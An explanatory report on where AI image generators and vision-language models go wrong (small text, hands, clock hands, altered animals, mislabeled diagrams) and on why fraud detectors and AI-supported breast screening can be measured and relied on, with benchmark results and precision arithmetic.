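Small lettering is hard for two reasons. Stable Diffusion works on a compressed picture that stores four numbers for each block of 8 by 8 pixels, and a small letter may cover only one or two blocks. Its text encoder also receives words as tokens instead of individual letters, which is the same reason language models miscount the letters in a word.

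Hands are small, and their fingers bend and overlap, so photographs often show only some of the fingers. A network may learn that a finger usually has another beside it without learning how many fingers a hand should have. Training does little to correct this because it averages the error over the whole picture, so a hand that fills 1 percent of the picture contributes only about 1 percent of the average.

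These explanations fit the design of open diffusion models, but the one for hands is plausible and largely untested. The developers of the leading commercial generators publish few details about how their systems work.

### Faults that have become rare

Ghosh and colleagues built GenEval to check generated pictures one object at a time. It has 553 short prompts for one object, two objects, two to four of the same object, an object in a given color, two objects in a given position, or two objects in different colors. A picture passes only if every element is right. For "a photo of a red apple and a green chair", an object detector first looks for an apple and a chair. The program then crops the picture around each object, replaces the background with gray and uses CLIP to choose the closest color name. For other prompts, it counts the detected objects or compares their positions.

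In 2023, the best open model that Ghosh and colleagues tested passed 61 percent of the time. The highest scores were 15 percent for placing objects in the right relative position and 35 percent for drawing two objects in different colors.

Leading generators now get nearly all of these prompts right. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 23,000 human judgments of pictures from eight generators. People judged 96.7 percent of Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's pictures correct when a language model had first rewritten the prompts in more detail. Three other generators from 2024 and 2025 scored about 95 percent.

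GenEval's automatic checks scored the same Gemini pictures at only 82.1 percent. If the human judgments are right, at least four-fifths of the pictures GenEval failed were correct. Its detector was trained on older photographs and missed objects drawn in less familiar ways. *EPIC* (2026), a paper on making generators follow prompts more closely, used GPT-5.5 to recheck pictures that GenEval had failed. GPT-5.5 accepted 75 of the 90 marked wrong for putting colors on the wrong objects and 35 of the 41 marked wrong for showing the wrong number of objects.

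The leading generators therefore now rarely make mistakes with two to four common objects, the color of a single object, different colors on two objects, or a simple "left of" or "above". Extra fingers also seem to be much less common now, but GenEval didn't test hands, so its scores don't show by how much.

Rewriting the prompts accounts for a surprising amount of this progress. People judged 73.1 percent of the pictures from Flux.1-dev, an open model released in 2024, to be correct with the original prompts and 95.3 percent with the rewritten ones. Given a fuller description, the model could evidently draw most of the scenes it had been getting wrong.

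### What the leading generators still get wrong

Image models still make errors when a prompt combines many requirements. GenEval 2 has 800 prompts, each with three to ten elements (objects, numbers, attributes or relations). One prompt is "seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants". The best of the eight generators tested got every element right in 35.8 percent of its pictures. The generators had the most trouble with numbers, spatial relations and actions such as chasing. Individual elements were right much more often. If a generator had an independent 85 percent chance of getting each element right, it would get all of them right for about 37 percent of these prompts.

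In *GenOlympiad*, Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026) test that year's image generators with 801 prompts that they expected to be very hard but whose results anyone could check by eye. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass on a boat whose needle points at the setting sun. To grade each image, a vision-language model marks the relevant objects, for instance by drawing a box around each die, and an ordinary program then does the counting and arithmetic, because vision-language models often miscount when asked directly. On 117 questions that needed such marking, the grader agreed with people 91.5 percent of the time with the marks and 68.4 percent without them.

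The table gives the percentage of pictures that met every requirement. "Quantity" covers large numbers of objects, exact ratios and angles, and instrument readings. "Symbols" covers circuits, molecules and sheet music, and "World knowledge" covers facts such as flags and time differences.

| System | Text | Quantity | Symbols | World knowledge | All nine categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5 | 17.1 | 25.6 | 10.5 | 23.9 |
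| Seedream 5.0 Pro | 19.0 | 10.4 | 18.9 | 2.5 | 15.1 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 20.5 | 6.8 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompts rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 | 24.3 | 30.4 | 17.8 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, drawing with code | 65.4 | 40.8 | 45.5 | 27.5 | 40.5 |

These scores don't show how often the generators fail on ordinary requests, because Hu, Bell and Zheng looked for prompts that would make them fail. They also left out pictures in which the grader couldn't locate the objects. This happened more often with weaker generators, so the comparison may make those generators look better than they are.

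The last two rows help explain the failures. GPT-6 Astra wrote a web page whose code draws the picture, instead of generating an image directly. Code can repeat an instruction exactly 35 times or rotate a line by exactly 77 degrees, which a diffusion model has no direct way to do. Astra also had internet access, which helped with questions such as the current air quality in a city. Its pictures scored lower for appearance than GPT-Image-2.5's, at 4.61 out of 10 against 5.51.

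Rewriting the prompts more than doubled GPT-Image-2.5's overall score. The largest gain was on prompts whose answer the system must work out before drawing, such as the dice, where the score rose from 6.5 to 55.8 percent. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably did the reasoning, so the generator only had to draw the result. On spatial and three-dimensional problems, however, the score fell from 18.4 to 12.5 percent.

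### Attractive diagrams with false labels

An image model can learn what a labeled diagram looks like without learning which label belongs to which part. Anatomical drawings usually have thin lines leading to neat Latin names, and maps have place names in small capitals along a coast. A picture with features like these looks authoritative even if it labels a vein as an artery or puts a town in the wrong province. Such mistakes hardly affect the picture's general appearance because they involve only a few small areas.

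Readers used to be able to recognize such pictures by their misspelled words. *Can AI Draw Science?* (2026) describes a diagram of a biological mechanism with garbled gene names as "worthless". A correctly spelled name on the wrong part is harder to notice than a garbled one. If the user supplied the labels and their positions, the misplaced label is a faithfulness error. If the user asked only for "a labeled diagram of the heart", it is a factuality error, because the generator had to supply the facts.

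Tests of scientific illustrations suggest that image models are better at following instructions than at supplying missing content. In *Faithful, Enriched, and Precise* (2026), GPT Image 2 scored 0.66 for following instructions and 0.70 for precision, but 0.33 for "reasoning enrichment", which appears to measure the correct content a model adds when the prompt omits it. Nano Banana Pro scored 0.63, 0.73 and 0.28.

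*PaperBanana* (2026) also found higher scores for appearance than for accuracy in AI-generated diagrams of research methods. Given a description of the method and a caption, Nano Banana Pro scored 65.5 for aesthetics and 43.0 for faithfulness. GPT-Image-1.5, a late-2025 model, scored 37.0 and 4.5.

Results on factual pictures vary widely with the difficulty of the test. Hu, Bell and Zheng report that GPT-Image-2 fully met the requirements of 74.6 percent of the tasks in GenExam, which covers academic subjects such as history, music and biology. The same model scored 10.2 percent on the researchers' own, harder prompts.

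### How a model reads a picture

A vision-language model usually first cuts the picture into small squares. A picture of 480 by 480 pixels, for example, gives 900 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A network called a vision encoder turns each square into a list of numbers that also reflects the surrounding squares. Another component converts these lists into the format that the language model uses for words, often merging neighboring squares to save computation. The language model receives the results, called visual tokens, as a sequence followed by the user's question, and predicts its answer one token at a time.

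The answer therefore depends on both the visual tokens and what the model learned in training. A model will nearly always say correctly that a chicken in a photograph has two legs, but this doesn't show that it counted them, since text and pictures both make "two" very likely.

Researchers first measured this kind of error by looking for invented objects. CHAIR, which Anna Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares a model's captions with lists of the objects in each picture. One score is the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the picture, and another is the share of captions that mention at least one such object. If ten captions mention 40 objects, and three of those captions mention a total of four absent objects, the scores are 10 and 30 percent.

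In POPE (2023), Yifan Li and colleagues replaced captions with yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a fork in the image?" Half the questions ask about absent objects. In the hardest version, the absent objects are ones that often appear alongside something in the picture, such as a fork when the picture shows a plate. A model that always answers "yes" gets half the questions right, so the test also measures how often a model answers "yes".

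Both tests check whether an object is present. They can't show whether a model has noticed that a familiar object looks unusual.

### Counting the usual number

To test this, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, altered pictures of well-known subjects. They had an image generator draw 100 familiar animals and add a leg to each, then kept 91 clear pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They added stripes to sports logos, stars to flags, and rows or columns to game boards, among other changes. They also altered optical illusions so that the well-known answer became wrong, and drew grids in which one cell broke the pattern. They asked neutral questions, such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

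The five models tested, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, identified the subjects and counted correctly in every unaltered picture, but averaged 17.05 percent on the altered set. They did no better than chance on the optical illusions. Excluding those, they averaged about 11 percent overall and 2.12 percent on the animals. Across the whole set, 75.70 percent of the answers would have been right for the familiar version of the picture.

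Further experiments suggest that the models had the visual information but didn't use it. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of vision encoders, and it got the number of legs right 95 percent of the time. Removing the pictures' backgrounds raised the models' average accuracy from 17 to 38 percent, so the backgrounds helped trigger the usual answer. Asking the models to double-check, or to rely only on the image, made little difference.

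Some of these pictures are hard for people too. Volunteers with limited time scored between about 45 and 96 percent. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) mostly avoided this problem in *CounterCount* by using small numbers and clearly visible parts, such as a rabbit with four ears. They made 554 pairs of normal and altered pictures and tested 16 models with reasoning switched off.

| Answered by | Normal pictures | Altered pictures |
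|---|---|---|
| People | 98.9% | 97.5% |
| Average of 16 models | 91.6% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9% | 47.5% |
| Gemma-4-31B | not given separately | 64.6% |

Sonnet 5 was the most accurate model on normal pictures but was below average on altered ones. In 77 percent of their mistakes, the models gave the usual number, so the mistakes weren't random miscounts. The models overlooked missing parts more often than added ones. When the researchers removed a part, for instance to leave an animal with three legs, the models gave the usual number about two-thirds of the time, compared with 22 to 36 percent of the time when the researchers added parts.

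The 2026 average of 49.5 percent is much higher than the 17 percent from 2025, but the pictures differ, so only some of the gap may be progress. The 2026 questions offered four choices, which explains little of the gap. A random guess would be right 25 percent of the time, but the models still averaged 46.8 percent when they had to supply the number themselves.

Alzahrani and colleagues then tested what triggers the usual answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question changed almost nothing, so the subject's name wasn't the main cause. Blurring everything except the parts to be counted raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did warning the models that some pictures had been altered. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised it by about 4 points. When the models gave the usual number, they were also paying less attention to the parts in question, and artificially strengthening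 that attention improved their answers. None of these remedies came close to closing the gap with people. Recognizing the subject apparently makes the usual number so likely that the models often give it despite the visual evidence.

Older leading models had the same weakness on a different set of questions. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), GPT-5 scored 78.3 percent on original pictures and 46.7 percent on altered ones, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 70.7 to 46.6 percent. Showing a model both pictures often helped but didn't reliably solve the problem.

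Very few real chickens have three legs, so these experiments are weak evidence of how often models misread ordinary photographs. They are more relevant to pictures that people check for something unusual, such as a damaged part or a component missing from a drawing.

### A clock at 2:35, drawn and read

A clock is a good test of both tasks because its accuracy depends on two angles. At 2:35, the minute hand is 35/60 of the way round, or 210 degrees from the top. The hour hand is 35/60 of the way from 2 to 3, at 77.5 degrees. Advertisers, however, usually photograph watches at 10:10.

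*It's Always 10:10* (Cazzaniga, 2026) tested how strongly this habit affects generators. Each picture had to contain three identical clocks, showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Two AI models that didn't know the requested times recorded where each hand pointed, and a third model or Cazzaniga settled disagreements. The test allowed the hour hand to be slightly off and the minute hand to be up to five minutes off. The table shows the results for 20 generators that were current in October 2026, two of which couldn't use a reference drawing.

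| What the prompt contained | All three clocks right | All three at 10:10 |
|---|---|---|
| No time | not applicable | 69% |
| The times in digits | 34% | 21% |
| The hand positions in words | 30% | 18% |
| The same words and a drawing of the dials | 75% | 2% |

The averages conceal large differences between generators. When the prompt gave the times in digits, Seedream 5 Pro and two versions of GPT Image 2.5 drew all the clocks correctly in every picture, so the fault is no longer universal. Flux.3 and Ideogram 4.5 never got all the clocks right. Nano Banana Pro, the best image generator on GenOlympiad, got all three right in only 3 of 27 pictures, so skill at hard prompts in general evidently doesn't guarantee that a generator can overcome one strong tendency.

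In an earlier trial, six pictures had the requested time written on the dial, for instance in a date window, while the hands showed 10:10. The generators had copied the digits from the prompt without converting them into angles. Cazzaniga found no sign that describing the hands in words worked better than using digits. The drawing may have helped by supplying the angles directly, but it also made some clocks plainer and perhaps easier to draw, and the experiment couldn't separate the two effects.

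Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, studied the conversion from words to angles more closely. They asked four older open generators for clocks at every quarter hour. Fewer than 1 percent of the clocks had both hands within 6 degrees of the right position. The hands were off by about 90 degrees on average, as one would expect if their positions were unrelated to the request. They also asked the same generators for given fractions of a pizza or pie. About 20 percent of the pictures were within a tenth of the requested fraction, roughly the same share as if the slices had been random.

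The researchers then trained Stable Diffusion 2.1 on about 10,000 clocks. When the prompts gave the time in words, accuracy stayed below 1 percent. They replaced the words with two special tokens, one for each hand, calculated from the sine and cosine of the hands' angles. Sines and cosines give almost the same numbers for 359 degrees and 1 degree, which are almost the same direction. With the new tokens, accuracy rose to between 63 and 78 percent, depending on who or what read the clocks. This model's problem was therefore converting words into angles, not a lack of examples. GPT Image 2.5 succeeds with times written in ordinary digits, so a stronger system can evidently manage without special tokens.

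Models can also favor 10:10 when they read clocks. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025), a test of how well models read measuring instruments, found that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a large open model, answered "10:10" for 72.88 percent of photographs of real clocks, although very few showed that time. When models read gauges, they gave multiples of ten suspiciously often, and reasoning didn't fix this. *Have Multimodal Large Language Models (MLLMs) Really Learned to Tell the Time* (Fu, González and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models misread clocks because their training pictures show too few different times.

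Performance is improving quickly. The top score on ClockBench, a difficult clock-reading test, was 13.3 percent when the test appeared in September 2025, according to The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock*. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a top score of 50.1 percent, compared with 90.1 percent for people.

The experiment by Güzelant and colleagues also shows how much harder unusual times are to read. They used two general models and ItsAboutTime, a program built only to read clocks, to judge the clocks drawn with the special tokens. The table shows how often each one's reading matched the requested time.

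| Reader | Quarter-hour times | Other times |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 71.8% | 50.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.1% | 46.7% |
| ItsAboutTime | 77.7% | 77.6% |

If the generator had drawn the other times less accurately, ItsAboutTime's figure should have fallen too. It stayed the same, so the general models were probably misreading correctly drawn clocks. For a time such as 2:35, then, the generator may draw 10:10 instead, or it may draw 2:35 correctly and a vision-language model may misread it. A developer who used such a model to filter out bad pictures could discard correct clocks and keep those that show a common time.

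### How these errors compare with false sentences

Language and image models both produce details that are likely given their training, and neither consults a record of facts unless a developer adds one. But the clock errors have almost the opposite cause from errors about a stranger's birthday. The singleton rate concerns facts that appear too rarely in training data for a model to learn, whereas clocks set to 10:10 are so common there that models draw them in place of other times. Errors on TrapQA's physicist questions are more like the clock errors, because a strong association again outweighs the detail that should decide the answer.

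Image models also have fewer ways to handle uncertain details. When a birthday is uncertain, a language model can leave it out or decline to answer. An image model that draws a clock has to put the hands somewhere, and it has no customary way to mark their position as a guess. The same is true of the fingers on a visible hand or the towns on a map.

When a model misreads a picture, the information it needed was in the picture. Prior knowledge can even cause the error. A model that has learned that chickens have two legs can answer "two" without counting, while a program that had never encountered a chicken would have to count the legs. Programs that look for disease in medical scans can take similar shortcuts.

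## Why can pattern detection, such as fraud alerting, be reliable?

A fraud detector performs the same narrow task for every payment, judging whether it is likely to be fraudulent, and the bank usually finds out within weeks or months whether the result was right. The bank can therefore measure the detector's errors, adjust how readily it raises alerts, and decide how to respond to alerts based on how often they are wrong. Fraud is so rare, though, that even a good detector may raise more false alerts than true ones.

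### From a card payment to an alert

Suppose someone orders a €900 phone online with a card at three in the morning. In *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2017) describe the checks such a purchase goes through in a system modeled on that of a payment company they worked with. The card issuer's server first checks that the card is active and that the balance and spending limit allow the purchase. Simple rules then block obvious fraud, for instance by refusing any payment on an unsecured website.

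If the payment passes, the system calculates its features, the facts a model can use to judge it. Some come from the payment, such as the amount and the shop. Others compare it with the customer's history, such as average weekly spending or the location of the last purchase. A €900 phone purchase may be suspicious for a customer who normally spends €30 at a time, even though it isn't suspicious in itself.

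A model takes the features and returns a score for how likely the payment is to be fraudulent. Investigators also write scoring rules by hand. For example, a rule might give a payment a score of 0.95 if the previous one was made on another continent less than an hour earlier. The model can pick up combinations of features that no investigator has thought of.

The bank lets a payment through if its score is below the bank's threshold. Otherwise, it can block the payment, ask the customer to confirm it (often with a one-time code), or send it to an analyst. *Extended Empirical Validation of the Explainability Solution Space* (2026) describes a European bank that chooses between blocking and human review based on the model's confidence and the value of the payment. The bank scores about 4.2 million payments a day on 87 features and allows 200 milliseconds for each.

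Many systems check payments twice. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) describes a first check that takes at most a tenth of a second, and a slower, more accurate one after the payment has gone through. Investigators verify the alerts from the second check, which can take from minutes to days. Any further payments on the card during that time provide more evidence.

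The bank learns whether a payment was fraudulent in one of three ways. An investigator may call the cardholder to ask. The cardholder may notice a strange charge and dispute it, which can lead to a chargeback, or return of the money. *Predictive Modeling with Delayed Information* (2018) lists chargebacks among the most common labels for online fraud. If nobody complains within a set time, such as a month, the system records the payment as genuine. These outcomes become the labels used to train the next version of the model.

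### Models that score payments

Fraud detection usually relies on boosted decision trees. A decision tree checks a series of conditions, such as whether a payment exceeds €500 and whether the customer has used the shop before, and outputs a number. A single tree is not very accurate, so the software builds hundreds, training each new tree to correct the errors of the earlier ones, and adds up their outputs. *A Controlled LLM Workflow for Evidence-Grounded Diagnosis of Risk Score Differences* (2026) lists three programs of this type, XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, as common in industry because they are fast and accurate on large numbers of payments.

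Other detectors use neural networks. Some process a card's payments in order, so they can detect a sudden change in behavior. Others treat cards, shops and devices as points in a graph, with payments as the links between them. The graph can show that ten apparently unrelated cards have all been used on one phone.

Most pattern detection models, such as those used for fraud alerts, don't generate text. Stripe, a large payment company, uses transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, to detect complex fraud. But in Complex Systems' podcast interview *The past, present, and future of AI, with Stripe*, the company described using language models for other work, such as letting businesses ask questions about their payment data in plain English. *A Controlled LLM Workflow* similarly uses a conventional model to score payments and a language model to explain why two payments got different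 scores. An ordinary program then checks the explanation against the recorded evidence.

### Why most alerts can be false

Three measures describe a detector's errors. Recall is the share of real frauds that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of honest payments that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real frauds. Precision depends on the other two and on the base rate, the share of all payments that are fraudulent:

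precision = rb / (rb + f(1 − b))

where r is recall, f is the false positive rate and b is the base rate.

Suppose 1,000 of 1,000,000 payments are fraudulent, and a detector has a recall of 90 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. It catches 900 frauds. It also flags 1 percent of the 999,000 honest payments, which is 9,990 false alerts. Only 900 of its 10,890 alerts are right, a precision of about 8 percent. Precision is this low because there are 999 honest payments for every fraudulent one.

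The table shows how precision changes with the false positive rate and the base rate, with recall fixed at 90 percent.

| Base rate | False positive rate | True alerts per million payments | False alerts per million payments | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 900 | 999 | 47% |
| 0.015% | 1% | 135 | about 10,000 | 1% |
| 0.015% | 0.1% | 135 | about 1,000 | 12% |

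The lower base rate comes from the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud* (EBA and ECB, 2025). In 2024, about 0.015 percent of payments with European cards were fraudulent, or 0.033 percent by value. These figures count only payments that went through, so fraud is more common among attempted payments. Card fraud was about 17 times as common in payments where the other party was outside the European Economic Area as in domestic payments, so an alert is more likely to be right for these payments than for domestic ones.

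Low precision can be acceptable if an alert triggers only a cheap check. The average loss per case of UK card fraud in 2025 was £158, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the trade body for British banks. If each of the 900 frauds in the first row would have cost that much, stopping them all would save about £142,000, or £13 per alert across 10,890 alerts. That is far more than it costs to ask a customer to confirm a payment in an app. The real saving would be smaller, because criminals trick some customers into handing over their one-time codes, but a check that costs a few pence can be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every fraud.

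With a false positive rate of 1 percent, an honest customer who makes 300 card payments a year would face about three unnecessary checks. These are a minor nuisance if the customer only has to tap a button, but a serious one if the bank declines the payment. If it declined every flagged payment, the bank would turn away 11 honest payments for every fraud it stopped.

A bank can limit this harm by first deciding how many false alerts it will accept. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) uses recent scores to set a threshold that should flag about 0.15 percent of honest payments, and updates it as the scores change. In a test on 118,108 payments, 1,141 of the model's 1,331 alerts were for actual frauds, a precision of 86 percent. The model missed 2,923 other frauds, so its recall was only 28 percent.

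That precision also depends heavily on the test data, in which 3.4 percent of payments were fraudulent. If only 0.1 percent were fraudulent, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 14 percent. A published precision is therefore hard to interpret without the base rate of fraud.

### Testing a detector realistically

Fraud detection's best-known public data set contains 284,807 payments made by European cardholders over two days in September 2013, of which 492 were fraudulent. A program that never raised an alert would be 99.8 percent accurate on this data set but catch no fraud, so researchers report precision and recall instead of accuracy. They still use the data set because banks rarely release payment records. *Adaptive Machine Learning for Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, 2015) attributes this to confidentiality. To protect customers, the data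 set's publishers replaced most of the features with mathematical combinations of them.

Two days of payment data can't show how well a detector works when the true outcomes arrive weeks later. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues criticize most earlier research for assuming that the correct label for every payment is available almost immediately. But investigators can check only a few alerts a day, and the other labels arrive later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this wait the "blind period" and estimates that confirming a suspected problem with a model can take six months or longer.

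Dal Pozzolo and colleagues designed a test that copies these conditions, using more than 75 million online payments from three years. Each day, the detector ranks that day's payments by risk, and investigators check the cards with the riskiest ones. The detector gets the labels from these checks quickly and the rest only after a delay. Its score is the share of checked cards that turn out to be fraudulent. If 40 of 100 checked cards are fraudulent, the score is 40 percent. If only 50 cards were fraudulent that day, the best possible score is 50 percent, so the detector achieved 80 percent of the maximum.

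The investigators' labels are recent but cover only payments that already looked suspicious, while the delayed labels cover all payments but may be out of date. In a single model, the delayed labels would have outweighed the recent ones, so Dal Pozzolo and colleagues trained a separate model on each kind and averaged the models' scores, which they found particularly effective.

How reliable a fraud detector appears depends on the measure, as results on IEEE-CIS, another widely used data set, show. In *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce* (2026), LightGBM ranked a randomly chosen fraud above a randomly chosen honest payment about 95 percent of the time. Yet even for the most precise conventional model in the comparison, a random forest, which averages many separately trained trees, only 30 percent of the flagged payments were fraudulent. The forest caught 72 percent of the frauds and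 had an accuracy of 93.2 percent. Its scores imply that about 3.5 percent of the payments were fraudulent, so a program that flagged nothing would have been more accurate, at 96.5 percent.

### Results from payment companies and banks

Stripe's *How we built it* states that its fraud detector, Radar, assesses more than 1,000 characteristics of each payment in under 100 milliseconds and wrongly blocks 0.1 percent of legitimate payments. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show what share of blocked payments were fraudulent. Calculating that also requires the share of fraud that Radar catches and the share of all payments that are fraudulent. Wrongful blocks are also hard for any company to count, because no one can see whether a blocked payment would have been disputed.

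Stripe has also trained a large model on payment records. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Stripe's Payments Foundation Model*, the model raised the company's detection rate for card testing, in which criminals make payments to find out which stolen cards work, from 59 to 97 percent. The Stack, a trade publication, reports a 64 percent improvement, apparently the same result, since 97 is 64 percent more than 59. The share of attacks missed fell from 41 to 3 percent. That would be a very large gain, but neither account gives a false positive rate, and a detector can catch more fraud by flagging more payments.

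Industry figures cover a wider range of companies. UK Finance reports that in 2025 its members prevented £1.33 billion of card fraud and lost £594.9 million, so they stopped about 69 percent of attempted card fraud by value. Criminals succeeded in 3.78 million cases. These totals reflect every control that banks use, including PINs and one-time codes, so they don't show how much fraud the models prevented. They also don't count the legitimate payments that banks blocked.

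### Language models against conventional detectors

In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs*, Tan, Ma and Zhang (2025) gave six open language models the details of payments as text and had them rate each payment's risk from 1 to 5. They then gave the models the ten most informative features and 20 similar past payments, each labeled fraudulent or genuine. The table compares two of the language models with XGBoost and TabM, a neural network designed for tables of data. The first data set is apparently the public European one.

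| Detector | European cards: precision | European cards: recall | IEEE-CIS: precision | IEEE-CIS: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, payment only | 1% | 64% | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, with past payments | 33% | 64% | 64% | 68% |
| Gemma 3 27B, with past payments | 79% | 79% | 66% | 63% |
| XGBoost | 92% | 86% | 67% | 82% |
| TabM | 92% | 79% | 88% | 76% |

The language models did little better than guessing when they had no examples of past payments and had to rely on general knowledge of what looks respectable. In one case, a smaller version of GPT-OSS gave a fraudulent payment a low risk score because the amount was only about $12 and the email address came from a reputable provider. After seeing similar payments, many of them fraudulent, it raised the score to 4.

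The differences between the better detectors are uncertain, because each test used only 8,000 payments. The European sample contained about 14 frauds, so XGBoost's recall and TabM's differ there by only one fraud. The researchers also selected test payments at random, so a detector could learn from payments made after the ones it was tested on. This may partly explain why XGBoost's precision on IEEE-CIS is so much higher than any in *Trusted financial data for agentic commerce*. The language models were also at a disadvantage, because both data sets hide the meaning of many features.

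In a later study, *SR-Fraud* (Tan, Ma and Zhang, 2026), the same researchers used stronger models and addressed some of these problems. They used nine weeks of payments, in chronological order, from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company where two of them worked during the research. For confidentiality, they published only how each result differed from that of a CatBoost model trained once. The table gives these differences in percentage points, along with the average time per payment.

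| Detector | Precision | Recall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost, trained once | 0 | 0 | under 0.1 s |
| CatBoost, retrained periodically | +4.2 | +4.1 | under 0.1 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, payment only | −8.0 | −21.6 | 1.2 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with customer's history | −0.9 | +5.0 | 1.4 s |
| Full system with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +4.5 | +12.3 | 1.5 s |

Sonnet did much worse than CatBoost when given only the current payment, but about as well when also given up to 15 of the customer's recent payments. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 also improved with this history, though GPT-5.4's precision stayed almost 12 points below CatBoost's. In the full system, a language model reviews confirmed outcomes each week and proposes simple rules for borderline cases. An ordinary program adopts a rule only if past data support it.

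The language model's clearest advantage was against a new kind of attack, a burst of 206 small frauds in one week. Given customers' histories but no labeled examples of the attack, Sonnet detected these frauds at a rate 38 percentage points higher than the original CatBoost model. Retraining CatBoost raised its detection rate by only 9 points, because its latest training data came from before the burst.

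This is good evidence that a language model can help with difficult cases, but not that it could replace a conventional detector. Coinbase's sample included all confirmed frauds but only some of the legitimate payments, so precision would be lower in normal traffic. When the language models were given customers' histories, they all averaged more than 1.2 seconds per payment, while CatBoost took less than a tenth of a second. Tan and colleagues propose a design in which a conventional model still screens every payment and the language model checks only risky or ambiguous ones. They also found that newer releases of Claude and GPT did worse on this task, so general progress in language models doesn't necessarily make them better at detecting fraud.

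### A randomized trial in breast screening

Few fraud systems have been tested in a public randomized trial, but an AI system for detecting breast cancer has. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every scan. The AI system, trained on a large collection of mammograms, gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and highlighted suspicious areas. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains that one radiologist read scans scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10.

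*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The table combines these results with the detection rates in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper. Medical researchers call recall "sensitivity", and the false positive rate is 100 percent minus what they call "specificity".

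| Measure | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found by screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

AI support therefore found more cancers without more false alarms, and it reduced the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent. The difference in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the results are compatible with anything from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more. The trial was designed to show that AI support wasn't more than 20 percent worse on this measure, and it narrowly did so.

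The gain in recall may overstate the benefit. Recall here is the number of cancers found by screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so finding cancers that would never have caused harm would raise recall without helping anyone. The AI-supported group had 1.4 more detected cancers per 1,000 women but only 0.2 fewer interval cancers. The other finds could still have helped, because many cancers would have surfaced only at a later screening. According to the position paper, most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit.

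Most women whom doctors called back after screening did not have cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, gives interim figures for the first 80,033 participants. In the AI-supported group, doctors called back 22 of every 1,000 women and found cancer in 6.1 of them, a precision of about 28 percent, compared with about 26 percent for standard screening. A callback leads to further checks before any treatment, much as a fraud alert leads to checks, although the medical checks are much more worrying than a text message from a bank.

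The trial tested radiologists working with AI, so it doesn't show how accurate the system would be alone. In a Norwegian study, apparently of the same version, 87 percent of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening received the system's top score. Under MASAI's rules, finding each of the other 13 percent would have depended on a single radiologist's reading.

### When detection can be relied on

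Both detectors look for patterns that recur. Tumors in different women look alike in many ways, and criminals tend to reuse methods that work. Past card-testing attacks therefore help a model recognize the next one, whereas knowing some people's birthdays doesn't help it work out anyone else's. Larger payment companies have an advantage because they have more past payments to learn from. Stripe claims a 92 percent chance that any card used with it has appeared in its network before.

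The question also has to be narrow enough to answer with the available data. A payment made by someone other than the cardholder often leaves traces in the location, the device or the pattern of spending. It is harder to tell whether a customer is sending money to a scammer, because the customer is using their own device and wants the payment to go through. UK Finance points out that investment scams often begin with small payments that don't look unusual. UK losses from scams in which customers sent the money themselves rose by 19 percent in 2025, while losses from unauthorized fraud fell by 5 percent.

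A bank or hospital can use known outcomes to measure how well its detector works on its own cases, instead of relying on a published test. Card disputes provide these outcomes within weeks or months, and cancers diagnosed between screenings provide them within about two years. Few chatbot users keep a comparable record of which answers were wrong. The outcome labels don't have to be perfect, but biased ones can teach a model the wrong pattern, and even good fraud labels go out of date as criminals change their methods.

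The operator can use these outcomes to choose a threshold based on how much harm each kind of error does. A bank might ask a customer to confirm a payment at a fairly low score and block the payment only at a much higher one. An alert that is right 8 percent of the time is reliable enough to justify sending a customer a message, but not to be treated as proof of wrongdoing, because the bank would then accuse about 11 innocent people for every guilty one.

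## When does pattern detection fail?

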